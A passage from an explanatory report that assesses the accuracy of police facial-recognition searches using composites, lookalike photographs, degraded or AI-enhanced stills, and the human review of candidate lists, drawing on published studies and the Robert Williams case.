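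Other recent work does not fill the gap. González-Gazapo, Morales-González and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for tattoos, composites and witness descriptions. It ranked the right person first in 25.3% of searches on a standard set of face sketches, which an artist had drawn from photographs with some deliberate exaggeration. Contreras, Fidalgo and colleagues (2025), in *Gen-AI Police Sketches with Stable Diffusion*, scored generated police sketches by structural similarity, a measure of how closely the patterns of light and dark in two images agree. Their best method scored 0.72, where identical images would score 1. Two pictures of different people can score well because they share a pose and lighting.

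The Michigan State figures of 2013, despite their age, are a better guide for police to what a witness's composite will return, because neither the 85% nor the 25.3% comes from composites that witnesses made from memory. Today's algorithms might improve on the 2013 figures, but the results would still be limited by what the witness remembers.

### Searching with a lookalike

The Harrelson search could find the thief only if the thief's template was among the gallery templates closest to the actor's, and there are two reasons to doubt that it was.

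The detective and the algorithm may differ on who looks alike. People notice hair, expression and the general shape of a face, and a pixelated still shows little else. The algorithm compares templates, which even its developers cannot readily translate into visible features. A thief who looks like Woody Harrelson to a detective may have a template very different from Harrelson's.

Resemblance also does not carry over from one pair of faces to the next. Suppose an algorithm measures the distance between templates and counts two faces as alike if the distance is below 1.0. With invented numbers, the thief is 0.9 from Harrelson and an innocent man in the gallery is 0.6 from Harrelson, so the innocent man ranks higher in a search with Harrelson's photo. The distance between the innocent man and the thief could be anything from 0.3 to 1.5, just as two towns that are each 10 kilometres from a third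 can be 20 kilometres from each other. If it is 1.3, the algorithm would not count the top candidate and the thief as alike.

Everyone in the gallery closer than 0.9 to Harrelson will also rank above the thief. Their number depends on the size of the gallery and on how close lookalikes' templates really are.

*Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* (Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) used a commercial algorithm to measure the similarity of 389 pairs of unrelated lookalikes. Most were celebrities, and the group had collected the pairs for a 2021 study by searching the web for terms such as "doppelgängers". On a scale from 0 to 1, two photographs of the same person scored 0.92 on average, and random pairs of people scored 0.05. The lookalike pairs averaged 0.34 but ranged from 0.01 to 0.96, so some pairs that people had picked out as doubles scored no higher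 than the average random pair.

Rathgeb and colleagues also counted how many lookalike pairs would pass as the same person at different thresholds, and repeated the test on a second collection with 4,305 comparisons. The last column below estimates the number of false matches in a hypothetical gallery of one million people, by multiplying the share of random pairs that pass each threshold by one million.

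| Random pairs that reach the threshold | Lookalike pairs, web collection | Lookalike pairs, second collection | Strangers above the threshold in a gallery of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 17% | 7% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 17% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 52% | 40% | 10,000 |

If a thief resembles an actor as closely as the web-collected pairs resemble each other, a search with the actor's photograph would place the thief among roughly the first 100 candidates about 17% of the time. In a gallery the size of Detroit's (49 million images), about 4,900 strangers would meet even the strictest of these thresholds, but Detroit's candidate lists had 243 places.

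Real searches would probably do worse than this estimate. The pairs in the web collection were striking enough for people to post them as doubles, and the photographs were clear, while the New York detective was judging from a pixelated still. Random pairs can also include people of different ages or sexes, so a gallery with many men of Harrelson's age and complexion could put more strangers ahead of the thief. Results also vary between collections. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) describes an experiment with a threshold that gave false matches in 0.1% of comparisons. At that threshold, 92% of the people in one dataset had at least one false match, but almost nobody in another did.

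All these experiments compare lookalikes with each other. Neither Rathgeb and colleagues nor the eight earlier studies they list tested celebrity substitution, in which an operator searches with one person's photograph to find someone else. There seems to be no published success rate for the method, so the 17% is an estimate from related data.

Better algorithms may make substitution less effective. When a search with Harrelson's photograph returns the thief, that is a false match, which developers train their networks to avoid. Rathgeb and colleagues built an additional program to catch such matches. It mistakes about 2.7% of lookalike pairs for the same person, and about 2.7% of same-person pairs for lookalikes. A police force that added this filter to its software would get fewer false leads from ordinary searches, but the filter would also remove the thief from the results of a search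 with an actor's photograph.

The NYPD's "virtual probe" merges the faces of two people. Research on passport fraud has shown that a blend of two faces can match photographs of both people. If the gallery held a photograph of the person from the earlier case, the search in the NYPD's example could therefore have returned that person, who had no connection with the new crime.

### Does the search only widen the pool?

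Police could reply that searching with a lookalike's photo only gives them more people to consider, and that a reviewer compares every candidate with the real still. This is partly right for lookalikes. In the example with one million people, the search would return the thief about 17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for 100 faces picked at random, provided the detective is right about the resemblance and the thief is in the gallery. A reviewer with a good still could then reject the candidates who plainly look different.

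But if 60% of the people sought are in the gallery, the thief would be on only about one list in ten. On each of the other nine, the reviewer would have to reject all 100 candidates.

A high rank is evidence only that a candidate resembles the actor, so the ranking is of little help to the reviewer. The reviewer has to base the identification almost entirely on comparing the candidate with the still.

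The comparison is also hard because the candidates resemble an actor who resembles the thief, so some of them will probably share the few features visible in the still. In a 2011 experiment that Rathgeb and colleagues summarise, both algorithms and 50 people did little better than guessing at telling lookalikes apart, although the people did better with familiar faces. Larger galleries should make the task harder, because they are more likely to contain a close lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an experiment on this effect, in which researchers used face search to find the most similar other person to each suspect in galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images, and then put those people into photo lineups.

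For composites, human review fails as a defence in the usual case, where the police have no picture of the suspect. The reviewer can only compare the candidates with the drawing, which the algorithm has already done. If the artist drew the jaw too wide, an innocent person with a wide jaw will look like a match to the reviewer too. Klare, Li and Jain published examples in 2010 in which a search with a forensic sketch ranked someone other than the subject first. They could recognise the errors because they knew who the sketches were meant to show.

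Showing the witness the candidates instead has the same weakness as texting a witness a photograph, as New York officers did. The search has already selected every face for resemblance, in this case to the witness's own description.

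## How do blur, low resolution and editing change the results?

A poor surveillance still shows the suspect's own face, so searching with it is more likely to identify them than searching with a sketch or an actor's portrait. The likelihood depends on how much of the face the image preserves. Police stills rarely come with a confirmed identity, so researchers usually take good photographs, degrade them by known amounts and search with the degraded copies.

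### An experiment with synthetic faces

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested five changes: contrast, brightness, motion blur, a turned head and low resolution. They made 50,000 synthetic faces with the image generator StyleGAN3 and used another program to label them by race and sex. From these they drew a gallery of 167 faces with roughly the racial mix of the United States, then searched it with 167 degraded images. The gallery included the people shown in 83 of those images but not the people in the other 84. They repeated the procedure 256 times with fresh samples.

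The matcher was ArcFace, a widely used open-source algorithm. For all images, a search returned every gallery face that reached the same threshold, the one ArcFace's developers recommend. The researchers also turned off the rule that rejects images in which the software finds no face, so that even the worst images would be searched.

Misses increased as image quality fell, most of all with blur and low resolution and less with changes in brightness and contrast. False positives mostly peaked when images were nearly undamaged and fell as the damage increased, although low contrast and high brightness could also produce many. The highest false positive rate was about one-twentieth of the highest miss rate.

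This is probably because clear pictures get higher similarity scores against photos of strangers as well as photos of the same person. Damaging the picture lowers both scores, so fewer strangers pass a fixed threshold. Cuellar and colleagues point out that false positives are therefore most likely when the picture looks good and investigators have the least reason to doubt the result.

False positives tended to be most common for Black people, especially Black women, and were often rarest for white men. Misses were generally most common for Asian and Black women. As the images got worse, the gaps between groups shrank for false positives and widened for misses.

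Several features of the design limit how far these results apply to police searches. A gallery of 167 faces contains very few lookalikes. The generator makes one picture per person, so the correct match for a degraded image was apparently the undamaged original, whereas in a real search the matching photo comes from another day and another camera. The group changed one thing at a time, while a real still is often dark, blurred and taken from above all at once. It is also unclear whether the false positive rate is a share of searches or of the 167 comparisons within each search. If it is a share of comparisons, the chance that a search returns at least one wrong face would be much higher than the published rate.

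Cuellar and colleagues conclude that face recognition remains substantially more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even in the worst conditions they tested, and that police should consider it a useful tool if it is properly validated and regulated. They list a false positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition, 0.1% for fingerprint comparison and 1.01% for firearm comparison. The face recognition figure comes from a 2019 NIST test that compared photographs in pairs. At that rate, one in a million, a search of Detroit's gallery would still produce about 49 false matches. The comparison is fair for checking one suspect's photograph against another good photograph, but not for searching a large gallery with a poor still.

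### Why other tests find more wrong matches

Conversely, *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino and colleagues' reconstruction of the Williams search, warns that significant blur or very low resolution can increase the FPIR. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each test counts as a false positive and how it sets the threshold.

In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) searched a gallery of real mugshots using blurred and shrunken versions of other mugshots. The gallery always contained another photo of the person being searched for. The researchers set no threshold and counted a false positive whenever a stranger ranked above that photo. With ArcFace, this happened to more than 1% of women at the heaviest blur, and to more than 10% of women when the search images were shrunk from 224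 × 224 pixels to 28 × 28. Men had fewer errors, and the gap between the sexes was much larger than the gap between Black and white people.

These are misses because the person sought was in the gallery but did not rank first. They are dangerous because a wrong face ranks first instead. Blur hardly changed the strangers' scores, but it lowered the mates' scores until some strangers ranked ahead of them. Cuellar and colleagues would have recorded many such searches as returning nobody, because neither the mate nor the stranger would have reached the threshold.

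The clearest evidence on thresholds comes from Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*. They searched mugshots of Black men using AdaFace, an open-source algorithm suited to low-quality images. They ran each search twice, once with the mate in the gallery and once without. They tested the threshold that worked best for good images, and also a separate threshold for each level of quality, chosen so that the two kinds of error were about equally common. The table shows the results for a gallery of 12,926 people with one photograph each.

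| Probe image | Threshold | Person in gallery: search returns a candidate | Person not in gallery: search returns a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Fixed, 0.495 | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| Undamaged | Re-tuned, 0.455 | 99.6% | 0.5% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | Fixed, 0.495 | 22.8% | 0% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | Re-tuned, 0.357 | 86.6% | 13.7% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | Fixed, 0.495 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | Re-tuned, 0.310 | 63.2% | 37.7% |

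The 14 × 14 images have an *inter-pupillary distance* (IPD), the number of pixels between the pupils, of about 5. With the fixed threshold, false positives disappear as the image gets worse, as they did for Cuellar and colleagues, but so do almost all correct matches. With the re-tuned threshold, more than a third of searches for absent people return somebody. When the person is in the gallery, a candidate that passes the re-tuned threshold at this resolution is correct only 66% to 84% of the time, depending on the gallery.

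No police force could re-tune its threshold this way, because doing so requires knowing the right answers. But operators can lower the threshold when a search returns nothing, as the Clearview AI software described earlier allows. This shifts their results from those in the table's fixed rows towards those in the re-tuned rows.

When a search always returns a fixed number of candidates, poor image quality can't raise the false positive rate, because every search for someone outside the collection already returns false matches. Michael King, one of the researchers behind the mugshot experiments, searched for his own face in a mugshot collection that did not include him and still got ten candidates (King, 2023). They scored between 0.33 and 0.37, but a likely match scores above 0.7. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, trained a program to recognise such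 searches from where the top candidate's other photographs rank. If the top candidate is the person sought, those photographs should also rank near the top, whereas a stranger may have come first because of one picture's lighting or expression.

Gallery size explains some of the remaining difference. In a test run for the 2025 review *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, searches with surveillance images ranked the right person first 62.0% of the time when the gallery held 202 people, and 48.4% of the time when added strangers brought it to 10,202. Earlier research summarised in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* found that first-place accuracy falls by a roughly constant amount each time the gallery grows by the same factor.

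A small gallery also hides false positives when there is a threshold. Suppose one in 100,000 comparisons between strangers reaches the threshold. A search of 167 faces would return a stranger about 0.17% of the time, by the formula given earlier, while a search of 49 million would return about 490 strangers. If blur pushes strangers' scores below a fixed threshold, false positives will fall in a large gallery too, but from a much higher starting point.

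The choice of threshold probably also explains why two studies disagree about demographic gaps. Cuellar and colleagues found that gaps in false positives shrank as image quality fell, but they kept one threshold, so false positives became rare for every group. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, set a new threshold for each type of image to keep the average false match rate at one in 1,000. He used pairs of synthetic images to test a commercial system that forensic laboratories use. On passport photographs, the results hardly differed between groups. On simulated CCTV stills and video, the system falsely matched different people two to three times as often as average when both were South Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean, and almost never when both were European. Tests on real photographs showed bias in the same direction,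 but the bias was roughly half as large when the synthetic images came from a second generator.

At that false match rate, the commercial system missed 17.1% of same-person pairs with CCTV stills and 44.0% with video. These figures depend on the minimum face size, a setting that an operator might never look at. At the default, the system found no face in 22% of the images, mostly stills and video frames with small faces. After Geradts lowered the minimum, that share fell to 3.3%. An evaluation that kept the default and ignored the failures would have left out most of the hard images and reported a better result.

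All the experiments so far used good gallery photographs. If the gallery photographs are poor as well, false matches may have another source. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2023) shows that faces damaged beyond recognition tend to form a single cluster, so an algorithm can rate two such pictures of different people as similar.

### Rescaling pixels and inventing them

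Some edits only rescale what the camera recorded. An image file stores each pixel as a number, in the simplest case from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The software that Cuellar and colleagues used changes contrast and brightness with one formula:

new value = min(255, |α × old value + β|)

Here α sets the contrast and β the brightness. With α = 2 and β = 50, four pixels with values of 12, 24, 36 and 48 become 74, 98, 122 and 146. Anyone who knows the settings can recover the original values by subtracting 50 and halving the result. Two brighter pixels, at 110 and 120, would become 270 and 290, but the formula cuts both to 255, so the difference between them is lost. This kind of adjustment can therefore destroy information but cannot add any. It can still change the search result, because the template depends on the pixel values.

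Other edits, such as the pasted lips, mirrored halves and 3D head models from New York, add information that the camera never recorded. Sharpening with generative AI does too. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* contrasts these AI tools with conventional enhancement, which does not add details from other pictures.

An enhancer has to invent detail because shrinking a picture discards it. Software may shrink a picture by replacing each block of four pixels with a single pixel of their average value. A block of 100, 100, 100 and 100 then becomes 100, and so does a block of 40, 160, 60 and 140. Nobody can tell from the small picture whether the original showed plain skin or the edge of a scar. In the same way, a huge number of different sharp faces would shrink to the same blurred one.

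Developers typically train an enhancer by damaging copies of sharp face photographs and adjusting a neural network until it turns the copies back into something close to the originals. Given a new blurred face, the network produces a sharp one that fits both the blur and the patterns in its training data. Many current tools are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the blurred picture. The same picture can produce different faces if the starting noise is different.

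Restored faces usually look convincing, which can make errors hard to notice. *HDRFace* (2026) presents a face restoration model and analyses its failures. In some cases, the input had lost the features that identify the person, so even a strong model could not determine which face to restore. In another, the face was broadly right, but details such as the corners of the eyes, the teeth and the earrings could still be invented or too sharp. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) warns that the result depends on the training data and may not show the subject's actual age or racial features.

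Generated faces can also be too similar to each other. Geradts had to discard 70% of one generator's West African faces as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of its Northern European faces. That generator worked from written descriptions rather than blurred photographs, so the figures may not apply to enhancers. If enhancers do the same, they would make different people look more alike, and more so in some groups than in others.

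### Does AI enhancement help a search?

*Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025) tested tools that turn a face to the front or restore its details. For each photograph, the recognition software had to pick another picture of the same person from a lineup that also held the five most similar images. The researchers ran the lineups first with untreated pictures, then again with every picture in them treated.

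| Treatment of the lineup pictures | Correct with ArcFace | Correct with FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| 3D head model (NextFace) | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| 3D head model, then detail restoration (CodeFormer) | 56.6% | 46.4% |
| Generated frontal view (CFR-GAN) | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| Generated frontal view, then detail restoration | 77.8% | 68.7% |

Every treatment lowered accuracy for both algorithms. The 3D model, NextFace, resembles software that American police have used to rotate faces, and it cut accuracy by roughly half or more. The loss may be a different size in police use, because police used a different product and edit the probe image, while Norman and Farid edited the images that the probe was compared with.

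The same tools did correct some errors. Of 30,535 lineups that ArcFace had got wrong, generating a frontal view and then restoring detail corrected 31.9%. Norman and Farid therefore trained a classifier to predict which lineups would fail, so that they could apply the tools only to those. They report that accuracy rose from 89.5% to 92.8%.

That gain looks too large given the paper's own figures. In the classifier's test on 48,965 images, treatment corrected 221 lineups and spoiled 31, a net gain of about 0.4 percentage points. Correcting 31.9% of all failures without spoiling anything would give almost exactly 92.8%, but an operator would have to know in advance which searches would fail.

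*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and colleagues, 2025), a study with Dubai Police, found a much larger benefit. The researchers damaged photographs in seven ways, restored them with a diffusion model, and compared them with another photograph of the same person. Restoration raised recognition from 29.1% to 84.5% overall, from 4.8% to 90.5% for Gaussian blur, and from 4.8% to 52.4% for repeated JPEG compression.

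The study reports 3,000 people and 24,000 attempts, but the percentages for each type of damage are all multiples of 1/21, as if each came from only 21 comparisons. If so, the margin of error is far wider than the published figure of about one percentage point. The 24,000 attempts also seem to consist only of same-person pairs, since 3,000 people times eight conditions (the originals and seven kinds of damage) is exactly 24,000. The test would then measure how often an enhanced face matches its owner, but not how often it matches somebody else.

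The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Most of the pictures in the lineups were already good enough for ArcFace, so restoration could spoil many matches but rescue few. Ugail and colleagues started with images that the algorithm mostly failed to recognise. Enhancement probably helps some pictures that would otherwise fail and harms some that would have worked. Tests on artificially damaged images may also overstate the benefit, because developers train enhancers on artificial damage too. In a NIST example with a real CCTV image, a search with the original returned the true mate with a low score, but after enhancement the mate was no longer on the candidate list.

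Enhancers built specifically for recognition may do better. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that its method beat competing ones both in how often the right person ranked first and in image quality. It also notes that developers usually tune enhancers for image quality, and that higher-quality images may distort the person's identity. A picture that looks better to the operator may therefore work less well in the search.

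When part of a face is missing altogether, more of the enhanced image is guesswork. In early 2026, after a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, social media users used Grok, an AI model, to digitally remove the agent's mask. The generated face led people to misidentify the agent as Steve Grove, a newspaper publisher. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) then tested AI unmasking on photographs of 91 US senators in medical masks. ArcFace similarity scores normally averaged 0.71 for two photographs of the same person and 0.04 for photographs of two different people. Compared with the senators' official portraits, the unmasked images scored 0.41 with ChatGPT and 0.37 with Gemini.

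At a threshold that one in 100 pairs of strangers would reach, 8.1% of the unmasked faces failed to match their owner. At a one-in-a-million threshold, which is closer to what searching a large gallery requires, 52.3% failed, compared with 0.005% of ordinary same-person pairs. Many faces probably still matched because the visible half was real. The experiment did not compare the unmasked faces with the masked photographs, so it doesn't show whether removing the mask was better or worse than leaving it on. The senators are public figures, and the image models may have seen their faces in training, which would not be true of most suspects.

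### What a high score for an edited face measures

The template also covers whatever an operator or enhancer has added, which can make a search go wrong. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 60% of the score depends on the part of the face that the camera recorded and 40% on the part that an operator or enhancer filled in.

- The true mate matches the recorded part at 0.8 but the invented part at only 0.2. The total is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.
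- A stranger matches the recorded part at 0.5 and happens to match the invented part at 0.9. The total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66.

The stranger ranks first because of a chin or mouth the suspect never had. Real networks don't add up separate parts of a face this way, so the example is only an illustration.

Enhancement also changes what a similarity score means. A developer who states that only one pair of strangers in a million scores above some value has normally measured this on unedited photographs. That rate may not hold for faces that share an enhancer's typical skin, eyes and mouths. NIST lists high similarity scores between strangers among the risks of enhancement, and advises users to compare every candidate with the original image.

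An enhancer can even make a face look like a particular person. In *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed a tool for very small images that covers the face in the blurred picture, because the identity cues there are unreliable. It then rebuilds the face from a reference image and a numerical description of the person's identity taken from good photographs. This is sensible when the person's identity is known. But if an investigator supplied a suspect's photographs as the reference, the restored face would resemble the suspect whoever was in the original picture, and a search with it would seem to confirm the suspicion.

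### Searching again with another version

Editing is quick, so an operator who dislikes one candidate list can make another version and try again. Suppose that the person sought is not in the gallery and that each search, including the human review, has a 2% chance of ending in a false lead. The 2% is an invented figure. One search avoids a false lead with probability 0.98, and five independent searches all avoid one with probability 0.98^5, which is about 0.904. The chance of at least one false lead is therefore

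1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%.

If a police force ran 400 searches a year for people not in its gallery, it would expect about 8 false leads if its operators tried one version of each image, and about 38 if they always tried five.

Five edits of one still are not independent, though. If they always led to the same decision, the chance would stay at 2%, and with partial correlation it would be between 2% and 9.6%. No experiment seems to have measured where in that range it falls. The *IdentiFace* trial described earlier suggests a strong correlation for some faces, since the system returned the same wrong person after each edit.

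Other results suggest that small changes matter a lot. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same photograph of one senator 100 times, and the scores against the official portrait ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, with an average of 0.42. Judging by their figures for pairs of strangers, the one-in-a-million threshold is also about 0.42, so roughly half the attempts would have produced a match.

Searching again with another version of the image can help if the person is in the gallery. If each version had an independent 30% chance of finding the matching photo, at least one of five would find it 83% of the time. But operators mostly repeat searches that have failed, and a failed search makes it less likely that the person is in the gallery. Suppose that 60% of the people sought are in the gallery and that a first search finds 80% of those. Only 23% of the failed searches would then be for someone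 in the gallery (0.12 out of 0.52). If the still were so poor that the first search found only 20% of the people in the gallery, the share would be 55%, so a second attempt is easier to justify when the first image was bad.

A test that scores one search per image would record a 2% error rate for the hypothetical police force above, no matter how many versions of each image the operators tried. A real case file could be misleading in the same way if it included only the version that produced a name.

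Repeating a search can also work as a safeguard if the results have to agree. Pangelinan and colleagues ran every search through ten copies of one algorithm that differed only in the random starting values used in training. For people not in the gallery, the ten copies ranked about four or five different strangers first, on average. The researchers accepted a result only if all ten copies ranked the same person first. With the 14 × 14 pixel images and the gallery of 12,926 people, this rule accepted a stranger in about 2% of the searches for absent people, compared with 37.7% for the re-tuned threshold. But it accepted only 28% of the searches for people who were in the gallery.

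## Do human reviewers and investigators catch the errors?

A wrong candidate harms nobody if someone rejects it in time. The NYPD tells the public that it has never arrested anyone solely because of a face search. Trained investigators first compare the faces, and detectives then look for other evidence. The department's current policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), also pairs the software with human analysis and further investigation.

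A reviewer works from the same pixels as the algorithm, so the reviewer may also misjudge a still that the software gets wrong. An investigator can use facts that the image doesn't contain, such as a suspect's height or phone records, but somebody has to collect them.

### Matching two faces

Matching photographs of strangers is much harder than recognising friends, which most people can do even from bad photographs. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 untrained people judged pairs of sharp, evenly lit photographs and were right 89.9% of the time, even though both pictures of any one person came from a single session. The Kent Face Matching Test used pictures from different months, one of them less controlled, and accuracy fell to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

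Merino and colleagues review both tests in *Peepers & Pixels*, the paper that reconstructs the Williams search. Their own experiment measured how well people compare faces when one picture has low resolution. They showed 320 pairs of mugshots to each of 100 untrained students and university employees. One picture in each pair kept its full resolution, with about 100 pixels between the pupils. The researchers shrank the other until that distance was 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels, then enlarged it to match the first picture's size. According to forensic guidance that the paper cites, face search software generally works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the pupils, so even the 30-pixel images were poor.

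At each resolution, half the pairs showed the same person and half showed two different people. To imitate a candidate list, the researchers chose difficult pairs, in which ArcFace had scored pictures of the same person as dissimilar or pictures of different people as similar. Participants had 15 seconds to answer "No", "Probably not", "Unsure", "Probably yes" or "Yes". The last column of the table shows how ArcFace did on the same pairs.

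| Pixels between the pupils | Correct, same person | Correct, different people | Correct, all pairs | Certainty | ArcFace correct, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

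Accuracy fell by almost half from the top row to the bottom, but certainty hardly changed. The certainty figure counts a plain "Yes" or "No" as 1, a "Probably" as a half and an "Unsure" as 0, so 77% at 10 pixels means that at least 54% of the answers were a plain "Yes" or "No", not that people felt 77% sure. Participants also answered faster at the lowest resolutions, in about 4.5 seconds instead of nearly 6, perhaps because there was less to look at.

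The scores below 50% may understate people's ability, because "Unsure" apparently counted as a wrong answer. Based on the certainty figures, at most 29.3% of answers at 5 pixels were "Unsure". If all of those are excluded, at most 51% of the remaining answers were right, so people had essentially no ability to judge the pictures at that resolution. At 10 pixels, the same adjustment gives at most 66%, so they may still have had some ability.

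The different-people column matters most for false leads. Even at 30 pixels, participants failed to recognise almost a third of those pairs as different people.

ArcFace did far better than the participants at resolutions down to 10 pixels, which suggests that the human is the weaker part of the system when the still is mediocre. But ArcFace was judging single pairs, with a match threshold that one in 10,000 pairs of strangers would meet. In a search of Detroit's gallery, thousands of strangers would meet that threshold, and somebody would have to choose among them.

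At 5 pixels the participants beat the algorithm. Merino and colleagues think the participants relied on hair, ears and the outline of the head, which algorithms may not use. This is an argument for human review of very poor images, since a person can contribute information that the software lacks. However, the participants got only 42.7% of the different-people pairs right, which is a weak safeguard. ArcFace's result at 5 pixels is also odd, because it accepted about two-thirds of the different-people pairs, whereas a fixed threshold in the earlier mugshot experiments rejected almost everyone at a similar resolution. Given this discrepancy and the small sample of 64 pairs at each level, the 5-pixel row deserves less weight than the others.

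Earlier experiments also found that poor images reduce accuracy. In one, 80 untrained people compared photographs with CCTV stills, and their accuracy dropped by roughly 6% to 18% as video quality fell. They reported that the eyes, nose and mouth became hard to make out, particularly on darker skin. Reviewers in New York are supposed to compare such features, and the NYPD's 2020 patrol guide lists eyes, ears, nose and chin. When the pupils are 5 pixels apart, an eye is only two or three pixels wide.

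### Why a candidate list is harder

A reviewer in a real search sees faces that software selected for their similarity to the suspect's photo. Detroit's software picked 243 images out of 49 million, or about one in 200,000. If none of them showed the thief, the analyst was looking at the few hundred most similar wrong faces in a state of ten million people. The pairs in *Peepers & Pixels* were difficult, but they came from a pool of fewer than 9,000 men in each racial group, so the strangers on a police candidate list probably look more alike than those in the experiment.

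A long list also gives the reviewer many chances to go wrong. Suppose a reviewer would mistake any one of these lookalikes for the suspect 2% of the time, an invented figure. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one on a list of k wrong faces would be

1 − 0.98^k,

which is 33% for 20 faces and over 99% for 243. Real reviewers compare candidates with each other and report only the best, so their errors aren't independent and the true figure would differ. Still, the longer list that lowers an algorithm's FNIR in a benchmark makes the reviewer's work harder, and the benchmark records only the benefit.

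In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on real lists of this kind from a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. Given an applicant's photograph, participants searched for the same person in a list that the algorithm had selected from a large passport database. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

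The images were passport photographs, which are among the best that any face search receives. The group concluded that human error could cut accuracy to half of what benchmarks suggest. Police reviewers working with worse images would probably do no better, unless they are more skilled.

### Knowing what the algorithm thinks

A reviewer also knows that the software rated these faces as similar. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how such knowledge affects people's judgement. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two pictures showed the same person. Some volunteers first saw a verdict of "same" or "different", which they believed came from a computer or from another person.

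The verdict shifted the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the answer scale. The effect was the same whether they were told the verdict came from a computer or a human, although they said they trusted humans less. They could still tell the two types of pair apart as well as before, so they were still looking at the faces, but they had changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match. A reviewer influenced this way may notice that a candidate's ears don't match and still accept the candidate.

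Carragher and Hancock (2023) ran five experiments in which people matched faces with advice from a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. The advice made them more accurate, but they never did as well as the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often let its errors through, even on pairs that most people judge correctly without help. The missed errors are a problem for the police defence, which relies on reviewers to catch them.

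A face search gives a less definite answer than the verdicts in these experiments, because it returns a list of ranked and scored candidates, many of whom must be wrong. The stronger influence may come when a colleague or supervisor checks the reviewer's choice. That second person sees one pair of faces and knows that someone has already decided they match. Since the volunteers followed human and computer verdicts equally, this second check is less independent than it seems. A force could avoid the problem by giving the second reviewer the whole list without the first reviewer's choice.

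### Trained examiners and pooled judgements

Some people are much better at matching faces than others. In the passport study, specialist facial examiners, who had long training and experience, beat both the officers and the students by 20 percentage points. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) found a similar gap with 20 difficult pairs of photographs. They measured how reliably each person rated same-person pairs higher than different-person pairs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.68 for students and 0.93 for forensic facial examiners. The examiners had up to three months and their usual tools, so the gap reflects both skill and working conditions.

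But experts cannot recover detail that an image lacks. Merino and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Norell and colleagues had 17 forensic experts and 50 students compare studio photographs with surveillance images. The experts were right 94% to 99% of the time with the best surveillance images and 45% to 54% of the time with the worst, which measured 50 by 68 pixels.

The experts did have one advantage over the students, in that they became less certain as the images got worse. This could help police, because an examiner who reports "no conclusion" produces no false lead. The participants in *Peepers & Pixels* mostly kept giving firm answers instead.

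Towler and colleagues (2019) tested professional training in face comparison and found that courses of an hour or half a day had no effect on accuracy, although 93% of the trainees believed they had improved. A police force can therefore truthfully say that trained staff review its searches even if the training has not made them more accurate.

Combining several people's judgements is a cheaper improvement. If three reviewers decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

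3p² − 2p³.

Individual accuracy on different-people pairs was 68.2% at 30 pixels, and at that rate a majority of three would be right 76% of the time. At 5 pixels, where accuracy was 42.7%, the majority would be right only 39% of the time, because voting amplifies individuals' shared tendency to be right or wrong. Real reviewers look at the same pictures and make some of the same mistakes, so the gain at 30 pixels would be smaller than calculated. But several experiments have found combined judgements significantly more accurate than individual ones. Merino and colleagues found no evidence that police combine judgements in practice.

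Phillips and colleagues also found that averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The examiner and the algorithm judged the pairs separately, so the examiner did not see the algorithm's answer first.

### Robert Williams's case, check by check

The Williams case went wrong at almost every point where a person could have stopped it.

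The analyst first had to decide whether to search at all. The stills were rated "poor", but the search went ahead anyway. If the rating had stopped it, Williams's name would never have come up.

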